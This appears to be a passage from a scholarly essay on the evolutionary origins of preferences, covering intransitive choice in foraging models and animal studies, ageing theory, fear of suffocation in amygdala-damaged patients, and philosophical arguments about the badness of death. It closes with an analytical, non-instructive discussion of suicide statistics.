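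Vromen also thinks another design is more likely than either of Robson's, one in which evolution shapes how animals learn and decide as well as what they like. He allows that Robson's conclusions may still be right. The criticism is fair about the history, but the count of instructions and scores does not depend on any particular ancestral problem. It does assume that each food has one fixed value, whatever else is on offer, an assumption that later models drop.

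Robson has continued the project with a fellow economist, Larry Samuelson, in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (Robson and Samuelson, 2026). According to the book's description, they still compare how fast groups with different preferences grow. They also discuss evidence from neuroscience that utility is a quantity people feel, and the difficulties this raises for judging welfare. According to the same description, there is no consensus on what people's preferences are like, despite a great many experiments.

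### An unchosen option as insurance

An option's value to an animal can depend on what else is available, even if the animal never takes the other option. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, used this to show that an animal that maximizes its fitness may choose intransitively. In their model, the options stay available, and one may serve as insurance against a run of bad luck.

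A smaller model with invented numbers shows how this works. An animal visits one patch a day and starves unless it eats at least once in the next two days. Patch A has no predators, but the animal finds food there only 30% of the time. At patch B, predators kill it 10% of the time, and if it survives, it finds food 80% of the time. Patch C is as dangerous as B but always has food. If the animal finds nothing on the first day, it goes to the best available patch on the second.

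| Patches available | Chance of survival | Better start |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80% starting at A, 85% starting at B | B |
| B and C | 88% starting at B, 90% starting at C | C |
| A and C | 93% starting at A, 90% starting at C | A |

With A and B available, an animal that starts at A eats on the first day 30% of the time. Otherwise it has to go to B, where its chance of surviving and eating is 72%, so its overall chance is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.72, or about 80%. With A and C available, starting at A, the safe option, gives a higher chance because C is a better fallback than B. The best choices are therefore B over A, A over C and C over B, which is a cycle.

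Houston and colleagues' own model tracks the animal's energy reserves, up to a limit of 40 units. With A and C available, the animal should take C when its reserves are 14 or less and A when they are higher. C is better insurance than B, so an animal that has C to fall back on can take A at reserves where A would otherwise be too risky.

### Options that disappear

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, reached a similar result without predators or starvation. Their forager gains energy as fast as it can, but foods may vanish or return while it eats. Huneman and Martens work through a simple case, with times given in minutes only for illustration. Food A gives 20 units of energy and takes 20 minutes to eat, B gives 8 units and takes 5 minutes, and C gives 18 units and takes 10 minutes. A and C disappear after the first minute, but B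 remains if it was present at the start. A food that is absent at the start never appears.

| Foods at the start | Best plan for 20 minutes | Energy gained | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B four times | 32 | A, 20 |
| B and C | C, then B twice | 34 | B four times, 32 |
| A and C | A | 20 | C, then nothing, 18 |
| A, B and C | C, then B twice | 34 | B four times, 32 |

The forager prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, so its choices are intransitive. These choices also violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the forager takes A when only A and C are available but takes C when B is also available. C is the quickest source of energy, but it leaves the forager with nothing to eat for the second ten minutes unless B is also available.

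The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* applies this to a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. Because houses take different lengths of time to renovate, the developer may do best to buy house B when only A and B are for sale, but house A when a third house is also on the market.

Nobody could use the forager in the table as a money pump. A trader would need all three foods to lead it around the cycle, and when all three are available it eats C and then B. An animal can therefore make cyclic choices between pairs without being exploitable, so the money-pump argument gives no reason to expect selection to remove this kind of cycle.

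The economist Herbert Gintis commented in Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) that there is "nothing anomalous or even surprising" about McNamara and colleagues' results. He argued that the choices only seem to break the rules because there are really more than three options. Huneman and Martens make the same objection with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. You accept an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but when he offers cocaine as well, you decide to stay at home. The offer has changed your view of what tea at his house would be like. Tea with someone you think respectable is a different outcome from tea with someone who uses cocaine, just as eating C with nothing to follow is a different outcome from eating C and then B twice. The forager's outcomes are transitive when ranked by total energy.

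This redescription seems right for the model, because its builders decided in advance that energy was what mattered. It is riskier as a general defence of consistency, because someone who can describe options as finely as they like can explain away any cycle, and transitivity would then rule out no behaviour. The inconsistency still matters for predicting what a person will choose. Someone who knows only that a friend prefers B to A and C to B cannot be sure that the friend will choose C over A.

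### Shared risk and individual risk

Risky choices raise a different problem, because selection may favour accepting one gamble and rejecting another that looks identical to the individual. In a simple example, organisms reproduce by cloning, offspring inherit their parent's choice, and population size has no limit. One lineage chooses a certain 2.2 offspring per parent. Another chooses a gamble that gives 1 or 4 offspring with equal probability, an average of 2.5.

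If each individual in a large lineage gambles separately, about half have one offspring and half have four in every generation, so the lineage grows by a factor of 2.5 per generation. If a single coin toss determines the outcome for everyone, as a wet or dry year might, the whole lineage either stays the same size or quadruples. Over a typical pair of generations it does each once, so it grows by a factor of 4, which is equivalent to doubling every generation.

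| Choice | Long-run growth per generation | Descendants of one individual after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 2.2 offspring | 2.2 | 2,656 |
| Gamble, separate tosses | 2.5 | about 9,500 on average |
| Gamble, one toss for all | 2 | 1,024 with five good and five bad generations |

Selection therefore favours the gamble when the risk is individual and the sure option when the risk is shared. The average number of descendants is also about 9,500 for the shared toss, but that average depends on rare lucky runs. The gambling lineage has about a 38% chance of being ahead of the cautious one after ten generations, about a 10% chance after 100, and practically no chance after 1,000.

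The two gambles offer an individual the same odds, so an animal that cared only about its own possible outcomes and their probabilities would have to treat them alike. Standard theory requires this because its rational chooser maximises expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Robson derives a different criterion for cases that may include both kinds of risk. It averages over the individual risks in each state of the environment, takes the logarithm, and then averages over the possible states. In the example this gives 0.92 for separate tosses, 0.79 for the sure option and 0.69 for the shared toss. The choices are still transitive because the criterion ranks all the options on one scale, but how good a gamble is for an individual now depends on whether others share its outcome.

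Huneman and Martens note that when all the risk is shared, the standard theory still works if utility is defined as the logarithm of the number of offspring. This fails when shared and individual risks are mixed, because the individual probabilities are then inside the logarithm. They also discuss measuring an individual's success relative to the population average, but to use this measure an animal would need to know how common each strategy was in the whole population. They agree with the philosopher Samir Okasha that animals are unlikely to know this, and conclude that in such cases one should not expect each animal to make the best possible choices.

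Selection can even favor identical animals that choose at random, as in a squirrel example that Robson adapts from the economist Theodore Bergstrom. Squirrels that store enough nuts for a long winter have a 50% chance of surviving the autumn, because gathering is dangerous. Those that store enough only for a short winter have a 75% chance, but all of them die if the winter is long. If one winter in ten is long, a lineage that always stores little will eventually die out. A lineage does best if each squirrel has a 30% chance of storing a lot. An observer who watched two such squirrels under the same oak might conclude that they wanted different things, or that one had changed its mind between years, even though both followed the same inherited rule. Nobody has shown that real squirrels do this, and it is unclear how much of the risk human ancestors faced was shared, like droughts and epidemics,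 rather than individual, like falls from trees.

### Tests on animals

Experimenters can describe options to people, but animals have to learn by trying the options, which may change the animal's state. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, point out that someone who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later is not being inconsistent, because they have become full.

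They tested whether this could explain apparent irrationality in starlings. The birds chose between a larger amount of food after a longer wait and a smaller amount after a shorter wait, both of which gave half a unit of food per second of waiting. The experimenters then added one of two decoys, inferior options that gave a quarter of a unit per second. Every trial also included a 60-second pause, so the decoy with the larger amount provided more food over a whole session, and birds trained with it were better fed.

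Without any decoys, birds that received extra food to mimic this difference in intake had a weaker preference for the larger amount. Schuck-Paim and colleagues then trained twelve starlings with decoys. In six birds, whose food intake they left alone, the preference between the two main options seemed to depend on the decoy, though the result was just short of significance (p = 0.06). The effect grew over a session, as one would expect if hunger caused it. In the other six, extra food evened out the intake and the effect disappeared (p = 0.68). Six birds are too few to rule out a small effect of the decoys themselves, but the experiment shows that hunger can produce what looks like an irrational response to an irrelevant option.

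Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, tested whether males choose mates transitively. They gave each male a choice between females from two of ten inbred lines, and tested all 45 pairings of lines. Females within a line were genetically identical. They report that the males' choices were transitive in 95% of the sets of three lines, in both the original experiment and a repeat, and in 99% with males of an unrelated strain. Males kept in the dark and blind males also chose transitively.

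Each male chose only once, so the experiment measured the ranking of the male population. A group can rank options consistently even if some of its members do not. The agreement between unrelated strains makes individual inconsistency less likely but does not rule it out. The benefit to males is less certain than the ranking. The preferred females had more offspring only after the researchers left out one of the ten lines, which was very fertile but unattractive. When they corrected for how willing the females were to mate, the link between preference and offspring disappeared.

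*Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of a fish, fills part of the gap because each female chose among the same three males, two at a time. The choices of 36 out of 40 females were transitive. Random choices would be transitive 75% of the time, or in about 30 females. Most females therefore seem to have ranked the males, but it is hard to know how many of the 36 did, because random choices are so often transitive.

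Transitivity is also a modest demand. An animal could rank every pair of foods consistently and still not prefer more food to less. In *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* (2025), D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi offered twelve capuchins a choice between a favourite food alone and the same food with a less preferred one added. As a group, the monkeys preferred the larger offer in all four conditions. But when the added food was one they hardly ever chose, eight of the twelve had no clear preference with 10 seconds between trials, and five had none with 30 seconds. When the added food was nearly as good as the favourite, one monkey had no clear preference with the 10-second interval, and all twelve had a clear preference with the 30-second interval.

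D'Onofrio and colleagues had expected the monkeys to choose the larger offer more often when a longer interval gave them more time to eat. The result fits the idea that eating poor food takes time that a monkey could spend getting better food. If so, the monkeys were valuing their time sensibly, much like McNamara and colleagues' forager. "No clear preference" means only that a monkey's choices, about 60 in each condition, did not differ reliably from chance, so some of the eight monkeys may have had a weak preference for the extra food.

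Experiments on a microscopic worm, *C. elegans*, give the clearest contrast between inconsistent and consistent choices. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, researchers adjusted the doses of three isolated smells until the worms preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. They ruled out the possibility that this happened because different worms had different rankings. But in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, worms choosing between actual foods behaved as if they were maximising utility, and passed a stricter test in which the amounts on offer also varied.

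### Human choices and random error

People sometimes press the wrong button or misread a question, which can make consistent people look inconsistent. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but picks the wrong option one time in ten. If a researcher asks about each pair once, the answers will form a cycle 9% of the time, or e(1 − e) for an error rate of e. With ten options there are 120 sets of three, so about 11 of them would be cyclic on average.

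Changes of mind have a similar effect. Someone might rank three holidays A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B the rest. This person would choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. A researcher who looked only at which option won each pairing more often would see a cycle, even though the person's ranking is transitive at every moment. A fairer test is to add the three proportions, because their sum cannot exceed 2 if the ranking is always transitive, however often it changes.

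The evidence that human preferences are intransitive is weaker once researchers allow for this kind of variation. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, a 2025 review, describes violations of transitivity in human and animal data as "relatively scarce", citing work by the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and colleagues. It still recommends reporting the number of cyclic sets of three, because a cycle can also mean that a test has mixed several motives.

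Some choices do seem to produce real cycles. Suppose three dice have the numbers 2, 4 and 9, 1, 6 and 8, and 3, 5 and 7 respectively, with each number on two faces. The first die beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. If someone compares the dice in pairs and always picks the one more likely to roll the higher number, their choices will form a cycle. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* reports that David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna experimented with options that have this property and concluded that people's cycles reflected intransitive preferences rather than noise.

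These findings are compatible because Butler and Pogrebna looked for cycles where a reasonable rule of thumb would produce them, and most sets of options do not have this structure. Cycling among the dice also costs nothing unless a trader charges for each exchange, because each die averages 5 and switching does not change a person's long-run winnings.

### What kind of consistency to expect

Selection acts on how well a rule performs across all the situations in which an animal uses it. A rule that is quick, needs little brain tissue and is nearly always right can spread even if it sometimes breaks transitivity. Never breaking transitivity may take too much time or brain tissue to be worthwhile. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, say that some bad decisions can be explained as side effects of rules that perform well overall.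 The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues call such rules fast and frugal heuristics.

Some mistakes are also worse than others. Huneman and Martens give the example of a driver estimating how far a car will travel before it stops. Overestimating the distance wastes a few seconds, but underestimating it may be fatal, so a driver who always overestimates does better than one who is right on average but sometimes underestimates. The same bias could make people refuse to drink from a sterile glass because laboratories use that kind for urine samples.

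The behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty, who found that slime moulds violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, told Nature News that foraging animals rarely have all their options before them at once. They usually have to decide whether to eat what they have found or keep looking. Offering three foods side by side may therefore test an ability that selection had little opportunity to improve. The same explanation could apply to the hummingbirds, but it would need support from a study of how they encounter flowers.

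Huneman and Martens warn that one can always explain an odd choice as a side effect of a rule that works well elsewhere, and that such explanations are ad hoc until someone backs them with measurements and a quantitative model. Latty suggested doing this by training animals on foods that disappear and reappear with different probabilities. If McNamara and colleagues are right, animals should choose cyclically when the probabilities make that the best plan, and stop doing so when the foods are always available.

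On this evidence, people's choices should be most consistent where their ancestors chose often and mistakes did serious harm. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports a similar pattern in monkeys, some of which made cyclic choices between foods when they were full and chose more consistently when hungry. Our ancestors regularly had to decide whether to eat, what to run from and which child to pick up first, but they never chose between mortgages or pension plans, so a person's choice of plan may well depend on which other plans are offered. People also differ in how they weigh risk and delay, so two buyers could each be consistent and still sign different contracts.

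## The preference to stay alive

In every generation of human ancestors, people who drowned, starved or were killed by predators before they had children left no descendants. If evolutionary history supports any assumption about what a stranger wants, it should be that the stranger wants to stay alive. A tendency to protect one's life strongly affected reproduction, many genes must contribute to it, and other mammals plainly have it too. It is less clear whether the tendency is a general desire to go on living or a collection of reactions to particular dangers. In either case, people may care about other things more.

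### Survival as a means to reproduction

Selection favours survival only to the extent that it leads to more descendants. A bird that survives for twenty years but never breeds has a fitness of zero (unless it helps its relatives), while one that dies exhausted after raising four chicks may have high fitness.

In *Darwinian Intuitions and the Moral Status of Death*, the philosopher Vinding lists species in which the female eats the male around the time of mating, species in which the young eat their mother, sometimes while she is still alive, and a great many in which parents eat some of their own young. A mother whose body feeds her brood may leave more descendants than one who escapes. Vinding thinks such animals are unlikely to regard these deaths as a human would, and that some might even find pleasure in them. This is a guess, because selection can favour the behaviour whatever the animal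 feels. A mother that doesn't resist may feel nothing or a great deal of pain.

Human children need help for a long time. Hunter-gatherers rely heavily on others for up to two decades, according to *The importance of elders* (Davison and Gurven, 2022). A parent who dies early may therefore lose existing children as well as future ones, so selection has presumably made human adults fairly careful to stay alive.

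### Why selection on survival weakens with age

Three biologists worked out the modern theory of why this care for survival has an age limit. Giaimo (2021), in *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing*, credits Peter Medawar (1952) and George Williams (1957) with the first long discussions and William Hamilton (1966) with the first explicit mathematics.

Suppose a population stays the same size, so that a newborn girl will have one daughter on average, after allowing for the chance that she dies young. To use invented numbers, she will have an average of 0.35 daughters between the ages of 15 and 24, 0.45 between 25 and 34, and 0.20 between 35 and 44. A mutation that kills its carriers at a given age removes the daughters they would, on average, have had after that age.

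| Age at which the mutation kills | Expected daughters lost |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.65 |
| 35 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0 |

Selection against dying is equally strong at every age before the first birth and then weakens steadily. Hamilton's formula gives its strength for any population. Let l(x) be the share of newborns who reach age x, b(x) the rate at which they have offspring at that age, r the growth rate of the population and T the average length of a generation. The effect on fitness of a small change in the death rate at age a is the sum of l(x) × b(x) × e^(−rx) over all ages from a onwards, divided by T. The factor e^(−rx) gives later births less weight in a growing population, because a child born later makes up a smaller share of the population.

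As a result, genes that do damage only late in life can accumulate, because selection barely opposes them. Genes that help early and harm later can also accumulate, and selection may even favour them. In the example, a gene that killed every carrier at fifty would spread if it gave carriers 1% more daughters before 25. On this theory, bodies deteriorate with age because many genes of both kinds have built up.

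Selection can weaken with age even when every animal lives to be old. *The Rarity of Survival to Old Age Does Not Drive the Evolution of Senescence* (Wensink, Caswell and Baudisch, 2016) shows that biologists are mistaken when they explain the weakening, as they often do, by saying that few wild animals reach old age. If nothing ever died in a species and each animal had one young a year from the age of one, the population would double every year. Half of all animals would be newborn, a quarter would be one year old, and only about one in a thousand would be ten or older. Selection would hardly oppose a mutation that killed animals at ten, although every animal would otherwise live well past that age. The paper also shows that adding the same risk of death at every age leaves the pattern of selection unchanged. It offers a better rule of thumb, that an older animal has already had a larger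 share of all the offspring it will ever have.

### Grandparents and old fathers

In the example, a woman of fifty has no evolutionary value, which is hard to reconcile with how long women live after menopause. Giaimo quotes an earlier biologist, Bidder, who thought that if a man fathered a son at 18, the species "had no more need of him by 37", when the son could hunt for the grandchildren.

Davison and Gurven compared the shares of lifetime reproduction and lifetime food production that still lie ahead at age 40. Their figures suggest that Bidder's hunter still had much to contribute at 37.

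| | Births still to come at 40 | Food production still to come at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 4% | 7% |
| Hunter-gatherers | 8% | 45% |
| Horticulturalists (people who live partly by small-scale farming) | 5% | 40% |

Foraging takes people a long time to learn, and skilled adults produce more food than they eat. If they give the surplus to relatives, the relatives have more children and lose fewer of them, so a gene that keeps a grandmother alive can spread through her grandchildren. In Davison and Gurven's model of this process, the benefit of a long life shrinks if the people sharing food are less closely related or less reliable in returning what they receive. They also cite simulations in which indiscriminate sharing does not favour survival after reproduction ends. They call their results a proof of concept. The model shows that selection could have kept people alive into old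 age in this way, and the figures for food production make it plausible that it did.

Late fatherhood may also have favored longer lives. *Why Men Matter* argues that because some older men had children with younger women, selection should have kept acting against harmful mutations for up to two decades after the usual age of menopause. Daughters inherit most of the same genes, so women would have benefited too.

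### The wish to live in old age

The theory does not imply that selection has made old people less attached to life. Weak selection lets harmful changes accumulate, but it does not make a trait fade at a set age. A person's fear of falling depends on genes that were already active in childhood, when selection on survival was strongest. Switching the fear off at seventy would take a mutation with that specific effect, and the mutation would spread only by luck or because it also did some good earlier in life. For the same reason, we don't expect a liking for sweet food to vanish at menopause.

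One could reasonably expect the preference to stay alive to vary more among old people. If natural selection has little effect on the brain's alarms after seventy, they may weaken in some people and become too sensitive in others. There is a little evidence about one alarm, the distress caused by inhaling carbon dioxide. Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007), in *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, gave 64 healthy volunteers air with 0, 9, 17.5 and 35% carbon dioxide. Their distress rose with the dose, and the older volunteers reported less of it. Senses generally become duller with age, so this may have nothing to do with how much they wanted to live.

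More importantly, the theory indirectly implies that bodies fail. Someone who is deaf, in pain and the last survivor of a group of friends may judge, perhaps rightly, that life offers less than it did, even if their inherited tendency to recoil from danger has not changed. Age is therefore a poor substitute for knowing how a person's life is going.

### One desire or many aversions

An animal encounters particular threats to its life, such as a snake, a cliff or a lack of air. Selection could act on its reaction to each of these without giving it any idea that they can all cause death. If selection worked like that, people would inherit a set of separate aversions, and a person could lack some of them and have the rest.

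A woman known in research as SM comes close to being such a person. A rare genetic disease destroyed her amygdala, a structure on each side of the brain that helps to produce fear. For *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues took her to a pet shop, because she had told them for years that she "hates" snakes and spiders and tries to avoid them. She held a snake for more than three minutes and asked fifteen times whether she could touch one of the larger ones, although the shop assistant kept telling her that they were not safe. Someone had to stop her from touching a tarantula. Asked why she wanted to touch something she knew was dangerous, she said she was curious. She also led a group of strangers through a haunted house, where she laughed at the monsters and frightened one of them by poking it in the head.

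People have also held SM up with a knife and with a gun, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. Police records support her account of these events, but Feinstein and colleagues report that she often showed no urgency during them. She felt upset and angry afterwards, which suggests that she was not indifferent to being killed. The researchers think her brain damage made such encounters more frequent by making it hard for her to detect threats and learn to avoid them, though living in a poor area with a lot of crime also contributed. She scored close to the minimum on questionnaires about fear, including the fear of dying.

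SM appears to have held the opinions of someone who wants to be safe, but they did little to keep her away from danger. If she had a general wish to stay alive, it evidently protected her much less well than an ordinary fear of snakes and armed strangers would have.

Two years later, the research group tested a different danger, suffocation. In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013) asked SM and a pair of identical twins with the same damage to breathe air containing 35% carbon dioxide, a non-lethal amount in the experiment. Carbon dioxide builds up in the blood when someone cannot breathe properly, so a sudden rise is a sign of suffocation. John Wemmie, one of the researchers, had found that in mice the amygdala itself detects the gas, so he expected the patients to stay calm.

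All three patients panicked after a single breath. They gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013). *Extreme fear experienced without the amygdala* (Jarrett, 2013) reports that SM cried for help and later called the feeling "the number one, worst" she had ever had. In interviews, all three said they had been afraid of suffocating and dying. SM had not felt fear since childhood, according to Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013). The patients panicked again when the researchers repeated the test, but ordinary air had no effect on them.

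All three patients panicked, compared with only three of the twelve healthy volunteers. If each patient had the same one-in-four chance of panicking, all three would panic about one time in 64. But two of the patients are identical twins, so their reactions are not independent, and three patients are too few to show that losing the amygdala makes panic more likely. The researchers suggest that it does, because a healthy amygdala may help to restrain panic. The result better supports a more modest conclusion, that the brain can produce terror at suffocation without the amygdala, which it seems to need for fear of snakes and knives.

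A later experiment complicates this a little. Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016), in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, gave the twins isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart pound and the breath feel short. One twin rated her breathlessness 10 out of 10 and panicked. The other felt no breathlessness, and although she became anxious, she did not panic. Perhaps the feeling of not getting enough air triggers panic, but one pair of twins is too few to confirm this.

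The hypothesis that people have an evolved suffocation alarm is older than these experiments. *Chronic immobilization stress occludes in vivo cortical activation in an animal model* attributes it to the psychiatrist Donald Klein and notes that people with panic disorder may panic at small doses of carbon dioxide. Healthy people vary in their reaction. *Understanding rat emotional responses to CO2* cites a study in which only half of them reported more fear or anxiety after breathing the gas. This looks like the pattern Tooby and Cosmides expected, a shared mechanism with different thresholds.

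None of this shows that people lack a general desire to live. People can see that smoke, cliffs and lions can all cause death, and can want to avoid it. But this desire requires a concept of death, which a frightened mouse presumably lacks. Street thinks that reflective judgement in general came long after the inherited inclinations that underlie it. A person's judgement that life is worth protecting could well be much more recent than the ancient struggle for air.

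Terror management theory gives the idea of death a much larger role. It holds that people cling to their beliefs and self-esteem partly to hold off anxiety about dying. Hart (2019) notes that hardly anyone disputes that reminders of death can make people defend their beliefs, but researchers disagree about whether death is special or just one of many threats that produce the same defensiveness. The debate seems to be continuing, since Inzlicht (2025) published *The Reports of Terror Management Theory's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* a week after declaring the social psychology of death officially dead. An evolutionary objection to the theory is that it doesn't explain why our ancestors would have developed an anxiety that they then needed protection from. Fear of a particular danger is useful because it makes people move away from it, but dread of a death that nobody can avoid has no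 such use and may be a by-product of being able to think about the future.

### What people will risk their lives for

Almost everyone accepts some risk of death, for example by driving to see friends, climbing mountains or taking dangerous jobs for better pay. Economists measure the strength of the preference to stay alive by the sums people accept for small extra risks. Suppose 10,000 roofers each take a job that pays £600 a year more than a safer one and adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that year. Together they receive an extra £6 million, and on average one of them dies. Economists call the £6 million the value of a statistical life.

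The £6 million figure describes how people trade small risks of death against money. None of the roofers has agreed to die for that sum, and most people would refuse any sum for certain death, if only because they could not spend it. The figure would be different for roofers who were richer, had young children or enjoyed heights.

The idea of separate aversions helps explain why such choices can look erratic. Someone may refuse to step onto a glass floor that could hold a lorry, then drive home without a seat belt. Natural selection had millions of years to shape how people respond to signs of danger like the drop under the glass. A 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year can't be seen or felt, so people can respond to it only by thinking about it, which they may not do.

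### Staying alive as a means to other aims

Another explanation for the wish to live, which needs no special adaptation for survival, is that nearly everything people want requires them to be alive. Someone who wants to learn the piano, see a daughter married or finish a lawsuit has a reason to avoid dying. Any creature that had aims and could plan would have such a reason, even if natural selection had played no part in making it.

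Nearly everyone wants to live, but this is poor evidence for an inherited desire to live, because people with enough other aims would want to live anyway. The two explanations lead to different predictions in some unusual cases.

| Case | If living is only a means to other aims | If people inherit separate aversions |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless breath of carbon dioxide, taken for the second time | Little fear, since the person survived the first | Panic again |
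| A danger that causes no symptoms, such as high blood pressure | Concern in proportion to the risk | No concern until someone explains it |
| A person with plans who has lost the fear of snakes | Avoids snakes by thinking ahead | Picks one up |
| A person with no aims left whose ladder slips | Has no reason to grab hold | Grabs hold |

SM and the other patients behaved as one would expect from the right-hand column. People who take tablets for high blood pressure do something that no inherited aversion would make them do, so thinking about the future also matters. It would be surprising if even someone with no aims at all let go of the ladder, but such people are rare, so the case is hard to observe.

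Most people probably want to live both because they have an instinctive aversion to death and because they have other aims that require being alive. The aversion shows in feelings and quick actions, such as recoiling from a drop. The conclusion that it would be better to live another ten years is a considered judgement, and it depends much more on what the person hopes to do in that time. Evolutionary history still matters to such judgements because it has shaped many of these aims, such as the wish to see one's children grow up. People may therefore share the wish to live largely because they share other aims.

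### Bernard Williams on reasons to go on living

In his 1973 essay on the Makropulos case, the philosopher Bernard Williams drew a distinction that makes the last row of the table more precise. Some desires are conditional on being alive. A man may want a comfortable bed next winter if he is still living then, but that desire gives him no reason to make sure that he is. Williams called other desires categorical. A woman's desire to finish her history of the village does not assume that she will be alive, and it gives her a reason to stay alive.

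Williams used this to answer Epicurus and Lucretius, who argued that death cannot be bad for people because they no longer exist once they die. He replied that someone with a categorical desire has a reason to avoid whatever would prevent its fulfilment, including death. This reason doesn't depend on how pleasant the future will be, since the historian may expect years of backache and still want to finish.

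Some categorical desires give only a weak reason to live, or none. A father who wants his children to be happy wants something that can happen without him. That desire gives him a reason to live while he can help them, and it may sometimes give him a reason to risk his life.

Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman whose father gave her an elixir of life. She has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her, and she has become cold and indifferent. She refuses the elixir and dies. Williams concluded that an endless life would sooner or later use up anyone's categorical desires. *When Death Comes Too Late* (Hauskeller, 2021) defends him against critics, most of whom doubt that people would run out of things to live for. The critics can point to pleasures that do not seem to wear out, such as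 music or company. Natural selection supports neither side, because it never acted on lives of three hundred years and so could not have favored interests that last that long.

Whether a person could run out of reasons to live depends partly on what selection gave people. If it had given them a basic desire to be alive for its own sake, that desire would be categorical and could survive the loss of every project. Separate aversions to things like suffocating and falling would not give them that desire. A man who dies in his sleep at ninety never suffocates or falls, so his death frustrates neither aversion, though he may still have wanted to see the spring. Judging by SM and the carbon dioxide experiments, people seem more likely to have inherited separate aversions. If so, a person who had lost every project might still fight for breath in a fire without having any reason, in Williams's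 sense, to want another year. This does not show how often something like this lies behind suicide or a request to die, and such wishes can pass.

### Are human attitudes to death a product of selection?

Vinding thinks evolutionary history should make people doubt their attitudes to death. He uses cannibal spiders and fish to argue that a species' view of death depends on how it reproduces. Humans evolved in groups whose members relied on one another, so a member's death harmed the rest, which he says is why people see death as a tragedy worth great effort to prevent. If so, he adds, we should expect people to grieve more for a young person with much to contribute than for an old person with little.

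Evolutionary theory can make that expectation more exact. In the population described earlier, a newborn girl can expect to have one daughter. If four girls in ten die before fifteen, a girl who reaches that age can expect about 1.7 daughters (1 ÷ 0.6). By this measure, her death is a greater loss to her family than a baby's would be. Grief that followed the same curve would support Vinding's account, though people might also grieve more for a fifteen-year-old because they have known her longer.

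Vinding then compares death with dreamless sleep. Many people think that only conscious experience matters in itself. A dreamless sleeper and a dead person are equally unconscious, yet people wish their friends a good night's sleep and dread their deaths. An extra hour of dreamless sleep every night for sixty years takes away about 21,900 waking hours. Someone who is awake sixteen hours a day would lose as many by dying three years and nine months early, but hardly anyone regards the two as equally bad. Vinding attributes the difference to a companion's usefulness to the group, which sleep increases and death ends. He concludes that people strongly overestimate how bad death is in itself. He still holds that death is bad, and that people should treat it as bad, because of its consequences for beings who can feel.

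Williams's distinction probably provides the best reply. A woman who sleeps an hour longer can still carry out her plans when she wakes, perhaps better than before, but if she dies she can carry out none of them. Her friends can therefore have a good reason to treat sleep and death differently, however useful she is to the group. This reply requires that what people want can matter apart from what they experience. Someone who thinks only experience counts cannot use it, and must either accept Vinding's conclusion or regard long sleep as a serious loss.

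Vinding's argument also raises a difficulty for his own values, which give priority to reducing suffering. Selection shaped attitudes to pain at least as thoroughly as attitudes to death, and Street applies her evolutionary challenge to the badness of pain as well. If an evolutionary origin is a reason to doubt that death is bad in itself, it appears to be an equal reason to doubt that suffering is. Vinding could answer that people know suffering is bad by feeling it, whereas nobody has ever felt being dead. That answer would rest on what pain is like rather than on how people came to dislike it.

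## Suicide, self-sacrifice and the wish to die

Some people die when they could have gone on living, whether by suicide, in saving someone else, or with a doctor's help during an illness. If nearly everyone wants to stay alive, as the evidence about fear and suffocation suggests, these deaths need an explanation.

A few of these people may have no preference to live, and would not care to go on even if their troubles disappeared. Others would gladly live if the pain stopped or the danger to a child passed, but would rather die than let things continue as they are. Because this second group wants to live but has another preference that outweighs it, only the first group counts against the claim that wanting to live is nearly universal.

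When someone chooses to die, an observer may not be able to tell whether the person has no preference to live or has one that something else outweighs. The best way to find out is to see whether the wish to die goes away when the trouble behind it does. If so, the preference to live was probably there all along. Without some such test, one could explain every chosen death by saying that something outweighed the wish to live, and no death could count as evidence against the claim that people prefer to live.

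### What suicide rates measure

The World Health Organization (WHO) report *Suicide worldwide in 2021* estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide that year. WHO's *Suicide data* puts this at 1.1% of all deaths in 2021, the latest year for which it has estimates. This does not mean that 1.1% of people want to die.

Suicide's share of all deaths depends on how many people die of other causes. If medicine halved deaths from all other causes, the share due to suicide would rise to about 2.2% without any change in what people wanted. Suicide is the third leading cause of death between the ages of 15 and 29 partly because people of that age seldom die of disease. The suicide rate per person avoids this problem. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives an age-adjusted rate of 8.9 per 100,000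 people in 2021, or about one person in 11,000.

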